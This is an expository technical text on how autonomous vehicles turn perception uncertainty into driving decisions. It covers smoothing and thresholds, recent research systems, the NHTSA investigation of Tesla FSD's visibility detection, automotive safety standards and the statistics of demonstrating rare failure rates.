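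Klushyn and colleagues added uncertainty estimates to a trained corner detector without changing its predictions, since any change might require new certification work. The estimates were well calibrated in the image but less so after conversion to a position in space. They attribute this to the conversion, which uses a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate when the runway is far away and treats the camera's settings as exact. In fog at Charlotte airport, the detector failed in several frames, and the predicted uncertainty didn't consistently rise. A protection level based on those estimates would have been too small in the frames where the detector failed.

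### Who takes over, and what a false alarm costs

| | Who takes over | Time available | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging | A clinician | Often minutes to days | A second reading or another scan |
| Railway signals | The driver | Seconds | Distraction or unnecessary braking |
| Runway landing | Other instruments or the pilots | Seconds or less | Loss of the camera, perhaps an abandoned landing |

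A hospital can usually tolerate many false alarms, as long as its clinicians have time to review them. At 100 kilometres an hour, a train reaches a signal 400 metres away in about 14 seconds, so a driver who has stopped watching the track has little time to check a warning. Fog also obscures the signal for both the driver and the camera.

When satellite navigation works, a single false alarm does little harm because the aircraft can switch instruments almost at once. But one of the main reasons for adding the camera is to land when satellite signals are jammed or unavailable. A false alarm then removes one of the few remaining sources of position, and the crew may have to climb away and try again. A driverless car has no clinician or crew to call on in time, so it has to slow down or stop on its own.

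## How a vehicle uses an uncertainty estimate

A planner chooses a path and a speed, so other parts of the program have to reduce the uncertainty scores of two million pixels to something it can act on, such as "treat this patch of road as blocked" or "drive 20 km/h slower". Even a good estimate can lose most of its usefulness in that reduction.

### From a score to an action

Suppose a camera delivers ten images a second and the program computes one uncertainty score between 0 and 1 for the road ahead. The simplest rule compares each score with a threshold, but then the car reacts to every flicker. A running average over frames avoids this:

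$$\bar u_t = a\,u_t + (1-a)\,\bar u_{t-1}$$

With $a = 0.3$, a spike in a single frame raises the average from 0 to only 0.3. If the score jumps to 1 and stays there, the average reaches 0.66 on the third frame. With a threshold of 0.6, the car therefore ignores the spike and responds to the lasting change after a 0.2-second delay. A second, lower threshold for ending the response, such as 0.4, keeps the car from repeatedly braking and releasing while the average fluctuates around 0.6.

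Smoothing helps much less when errors persist. Suppose 0.1% of ordinary frames exceed the threshold, which is 36 an hour, and the car brakes only after three flagged frames in a row. If the errors are independent, it brakes needlessly about once in 28,000 hours. But a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame usually still looks like one in the next. If each flagged frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the same rule produces between four and five false alarms an hour. Waiting for three frames also delays the response to real obstacles. A detector that flags an obstacle in 90% of frames takes 3.7 frames on average to flag it three times in a row, about a quarter of a second longer than it takes to flag it once. At 20 metres per second, the car travels another 5 metres in that time.

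The right response depends on where the uncertainty is and how long it lasts. If high uncertainty scores cluster on one patch of road, the planner can treat the patch as an obstacle. If they cover the whole image, slowing down and leaving a larger gap makes more sense. If they stay high for many seconds, the camera may no longer be usable, and the car has to warn its driver or, if it has none, find somewhere to stop. The warning has to come early, because a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to take over. Stopping is also risky, because vehicles behind could hit a stationary car on a foggy motorway.

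### Missed hazards and needless braking

If the probability of a hazard is $p$, hitting it does harm $C_m$ and braking for nothing does harm $C_f$, then braking is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If hitting a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard is above about 0.1%. This rule is hard to apply because an average calibration error of two percentage points, which would be good for a segmentation network, is twenty times that threshold.

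Engineers can instead count what each threshold does on recorded drives. Suppose a detector passes over a million stretches of road, and 100 of them contain a hazard. The last three columns give the total harm, in units of one needless braking, for different views of how bad a miss is:

| Threshold | Hazards missed | Needless braking | Harm if a miss counts 10 | Harm if a miss counts 1,000 | Harm if a miss counts 10,000 |
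|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 9,999 | 10,009 | 10,999 | 19,999 |
| Medium | 5 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 6,000 | 51,000 |
| High | 20 | 100 | 300 | 20,100 | 200,100 |

Each threshold is the best choice in one of the three columns, although the detector and its AUROC are the same in all of them. Choosing a threshold therefore depends on values as much as engineering. A milder response eases the conflict. If lifting off the accelerator does a hundredth of the harm of hard braking and would prevent the collision just as well, the car can do it at a hundredth of the probability. This is a reason to react early and gently, and to brake hard only when the evidence is strong.

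Needless braking is also easier to notice than a missed hazard. It happens in ordinary driving, and passengers may complain about it. Missed hazards are rare, and in a supervised car the driver may deal with them before anyone records a failure. A developer who uses complaints and everyday driving data to tune thresholds will therefore tend to raise them.

### Confidence at stopping distance

Whether a confidence is high enough depends on when it arrives. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tie the two together with a stop sign. At speed $s$ in kilometres per hour, reaction time $r$ in seconds and road friction $f$, the stopping distance in metres is

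$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

At 30 miles per hour with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 25.84 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient $f = 0.75$) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt ($f = 0.25$). Perception passes if its confidence in the sign reaches a set threshold while the car is still farther from the sign than its stopping distance.

The confidence comes from five detectors, two versions of YOLO and three relatives of the transformer-based DETR, all pre-trained on the COCO photographs. The program sets any confidence below 0.20 to zero, then takes the mean and standard deviation across the five. If four detectors give 0.9 and the fifth gives less than 0.20, the mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.36. Vassilev and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a rough substitute for a proper uncertainty estimate and don't offer their threshold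 as a general safety standard.

Poor light, whether from fog or a low sun, had the largest effect on the detectors. Partly hidden signs increased disagreement, adding bad weather made performance worse, and all these effects grew with distance. So rain or fog can make distant signs harder to recognise when a wet road requires the car to recognise them from farther away.

The formula also gives a maximum speed based on the distance at which the detectors become confident. If they become confident only 26 metres from the sign, a car on a wet road can travel at no more than about 32 km/h (20 mph) and still stop in time. A vehicle could use this relation by driving no faster than its current recognition distance allows. Most of the study's results come from the driving simulator CARLA, with recordings from a test vehicle as a qualitative check. The study evaluated the perception but did not test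 a car that brakes in response to it. The detectors' confidence scores are also not calibrated probabilities, so a mean of 0.72 does not correspond to a fixed probability of being correct.

### Planning around several possible scenes

Thresholds throw away most of an estimate. A planner that receives a variance for an obstacle's position can instead leave room for the places the obstacle might be. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, enlarge each obstacle by a margin $r$ on every side, chosen so that

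$$P\bigl(\max(|\Delta x|, |\Delta y|) \le r\bigr) = \eta$$

Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the position errors along and across the road, and $\eta$ is the required confidence. If both errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, 95% confidence requires a margin of 1.12 metres. With this margin on each side, a parked car 1.8 metres wide takes up 4 metres of road, and a narrow street may appear blocked. The confidence applies to each obstacle separately, so with ten such obstacles and independent errors, the chance that all ten stay within their margins is only 60%. The detector also estimates variances for an obstacle's length and width, but the margin uses only those for its position.

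Chen and colleagues' main proposal, from October 2026, concerns when a car should do something about its uncertainty. Their system, called SIGMA, can send a doubtful scene to a large vision-language model in the cloud, which is slow and costs money. A doubtful object on a distant pavement doesn't justify this, because the car would drive the same way whatever it turned out to be. The program therefore samples several plausible scenes by moving the detected obstacles within their uncertainty. For each scene it computes the planner's cost $J$, which rises with deviation from the intended route and with hard or jerky steering and braking. The expected planning gain is

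$$\text{EPG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J(\text{cautious scene}) - J(\text{sampled scene})}{J(\text{cautious scene})}\right]$$

Suppose the cautious plan around a box in the road has a penalty score of 100. In 80% of the sampled scenes, the car has room to pass normally, which lowers the score to 60. In the others, the score stays at 100. The expected gain is the average reduction as a fraction of the original score, or 0.32. For the object on the pavement, the score is the same in every sampled scene, so the gain is zero. The car contacts the cloud only if the gain, minus deductions for money and delay, exceeds a threshold and the answer should arrive in time.

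In CARLA, SIGMA made half as many unnecessary cloud calls as a system that called at fixed intervals. Chen and colleagues also report a navigation success rate more than 6% higher and finish times up to 26.2% shorter among moving obstacles. The idea of scoring uncertainty by its effect on the decision seems right, and none of the usual perception metrics do it. However, sampling only moves objects that the detector has reported, so a missed pedestrian adds nothing to the gain. In the few samples where an obstacle lies outside its margin, the best plan may also score worse than the cautious one, which lowers the expected gain in the cases where a correction matters most. The system also assumes that the cloud model's answer is better than the car's own. This is uncertain in glare, where Mammen and colleagues found that most of the driving models they tested got worse.

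A car can also plan for the worst plausible scene. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) does this for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. A Bayesian neural network learns from data which true distances are plausible for a given camera estimate. If the estimate is 30 metres and the plausible range is 18 to 34, the controller acts as if the distance were 18.

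Miao and colleagues tried this on 45 simulated scenarios in which the uncorrected system had broken a safety rule. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened the corrected trips by only 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 failures to plausible ranges that did not always contain the truth. Worst-case planning depends completely on those ranges, which may well be too narrow in new weather. The test included only scenarios that had gone wrong, so the 2.8% doesn't measure how much needless caution the method would add on an ordinary drive.

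### Discounting an unreliable camera

A planner can keep a running belief, a probability for every possible state of the world, instead of reacting to each image. To update the belief, it first predicts how the world has changed, then multiplies the probability of each state by how likely the new observation is in that state. The framework for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). With camera images, the second step cannot be carried out literally, because nobody can list the probability of every possible picture of a green traffic light.

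Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, use an image classifier for this step. Their running example is a car at a junction that must cross only if the light is green and no ambulance is coming. A camera observes the light and a microphone listens for the siren. Suppose the car's belief that the light is green stands at 0.3 before the next image, and a classifier trained on equal numbers of red and green lights gives "green" a probability of 0.9. Then

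$$b(\text{green}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 0.79$$

If fog has made the classifier unreliable, this jump is unwarranted. Schäfers and colleagues offer two remedies. One discards the classifier's output when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which here would leave the belief at 0.3. The other gives the image less influence as the classifier's uncertainty grows. As a simplified illustration, averaging the classifier's output of 0.9 with an even guess of 0.5 gives 0.7, which moves the belief to 0.5. The uncertainty can be estimated from softmax confidence, entropy or MC dropout, after temperature scaling.

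On small test problems with complex images, the method beat end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which one network learns to choose actions directly from images. Adding the uncertainty estimates made the method more robust to corrupted images. Its advantage over a plain threshold is that the car can discard an image without having to act immediately, because it still has its earlier images and its microphone.

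Beliefs can become overconfident in the same way that smoothed scores do. The standard update treats successive images as independent, given the state of the world. Ten images that each favour "green" by 60 to 40 combine to give odds of 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. If all ten contain the same reflection on the lens, they provide little more evidence than one image. An uncertainty estimate that rises when the reflection is present would prevent this, but the update would still give full weight to every image that the classifier confidently misread.

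### An agent that is told what it cannot see

Segmentation benchmarks do not show whether uncertainty estimates improve driving. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, using an agent trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The Computer Vision Foundation's listing for the SAIAD workshop, *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains* (2026), includes a later version of the paper.

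The agent drives 150 metres along a straight road in CARLA and controls only the accelerator and the brake. Two cars ahead of it slow down periodically. The agent's input is a coarse overhead map of 4 by 25 cells and a few numbers such as its own speed. Its reward for each metre of progress falls from 5 at the start to 3 at the time limit, and it receives a penalty for colliding, running out of time or failing to set off.

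To simulate bad perception, the program deletes the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind, or all three from the map. One agent trains with a correct map. A second trains with deletions but receives no signal that they have occurred. A third trains with the same faulty maps and a code that identifies the kind of deletion.

The agent without the code learned to drive defensively, which makes sense if any seemingly empty stretch of road might contain a car. The agent with the code adapted to the situation and generally finished faster while still accounting for the risks. So the reported benefit of knowing the uncertainty is mainly speed, because an agent that can tell good maps from bad ones doesn't need to be cautious all the time.

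This result is encouraging about planners, but it is only weak evidence about current uncertainty estimates. The code is always right and specifies which vehicles are missing. Two cars always start in front of the agent, so the agent can infer from the code for "both cars ahead deleted" that they are there. A real network's score is sometimes high over a harmless shadow and sometimes low over a missed car. The field needs Grabowsky and colleagues' experiment repeated with an ensemble's output in place of the code, to measure how much of the benefit remains when the estimate is imperfect. How much risk the agent accepts also depends on the size of the collision penalty, which a designer has to choose, as with a braking threshold.

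### The NHTSA investigation of Tesla

The largest public case about a car's ability to detect its own poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras and requires driver supervision. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the opening document, covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles and described the problem broadly as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

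By March 2026 the question had narrowed to whether Tesla's "degradation detection system" works. Tesla introduced the system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. The system is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor, but it allegedly fails to do so and to warn the driver appropriately. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case, which now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, to an engineering analysis. Transport Topics reported that this stage could give the agency the basis for seeking a recall.

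NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

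Tesla started developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal November 2023 crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting for part of the period, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

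These are preliminary findings about particular crashes. The agency writes that the data "raise concerns", but it has not concluded that the cars have a defect. Nine crashes also can't give a failure rate without a count of how often the system encountered glare or dust.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, asks for much of what is missing. Many of the questions would be familiar to anyone who evaluates uncertainty estimates:

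- the confidence value that triggers each alert to the driver
- the counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the detection system, with the cut-off for each
- the time from when an obscuring condition first comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from there to the alert and to disengagement
- changes that Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and what they did to the rate of missed detections
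- the conditions that the system can't recognise at all

The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, only a driver who is looking at the screen can notice the alert, and an accurate estimate is of little use if the driver misses it.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. News searches in October 2026 found no published reply, recall or closure, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes the investigation as ongoing.

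The public documents don't describe how Tesla's system computes its confidence, and NHTSA is asking for the algorithm. So the crashes aren't evidence for or against ensembles, conformal prediction or any other published method. They do illustrate that a warning system has to detect glare before the cameras lose sight of the car ahead, and early enough for a person to respond.

### What safety standards ask for

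Three standards deal with limits of this kind. ISO 21448, published in 2022, is about the "safety of the intended functionality" and covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera that works as designed can miss a lorry against a low sun. Developers who follow the standard have to identify such limitations and the "triggering conditions" that turn them into dangerous behaviour. They then have to reduce the risk, for example by improving the function, restricting where it operates or handing control to the driver in time. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios directly and look for unknown hazardous ones through wider testing and, after release, monitoring in the field.

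An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is one possible defence against unknown scenarios, because it could trigger a cautious response to something nobody had thought to test. But the detector has its own limitations and triggering conditions, such as an unfamiliar road surface, and a developer has to examine those too.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 as a publicly available specification rather than a full standard, deals specifically with machine learning in road vehicles. It extends the analysis to training data, model development and the argument that the finished model is safe enough. It also includes measures during operation, such as checking whether the inputs still resemble those the safety argument covers.

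UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. A safety case is a structured argument in which evidence supports every claim. The developer has to explain how the vehicle will detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for, and what it will do then. The standard also requires measurements that would reveal a false claim after release. If a developer claims in the safety case that a glare monitor misses at most one event in 1,000, but it misses 10 of 2,000 events in the field, the developer has to revise the argument or the monitor.

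None of the three prescribes an uncertainty estimation method or a maximum calibration error. A developer could satisfy them with a simple test for saturated pixels, given good enough evidence that it works. The burden of proof stays with the developer and is very heavy for rare failures.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a monitor passes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

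$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million. A monitor also has to be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of one in two million would get through 3 million trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

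The natural trial for a miss rate is a separate encounter with a hazard, because neighbouring camera frames aren't independent. A camera records 3 million frames in 83 hours at ten frames a second, but a test fleet that meets a relevant hazard once every 1,000 kilometres must drive 3 billion kilometres to have 3 million encounters. That would take a thousand cars 30 years if each covered 100,000 kilometres a year. The bound applies only to the software version and mix of conditions tested, so a major update could mean starting again. A simulator can produce the encounters quickly, but the bound then applies to the failure rate in the simulator.

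Using two monitors helps less when both tend to fail in the same conditions. If each misses one hazard in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both should miss the same hazard once in a million, and about 3,000 trials per monitor without a miss would support that estimate. But suppose 1% of hazards occur in fog, where each monitor misses 5%, while in clear air each misses 0.05%. Each still misses about one in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors are unrelated within each kind of weather, both miss the same hazard about 25 times in a million, nearly always in fog.
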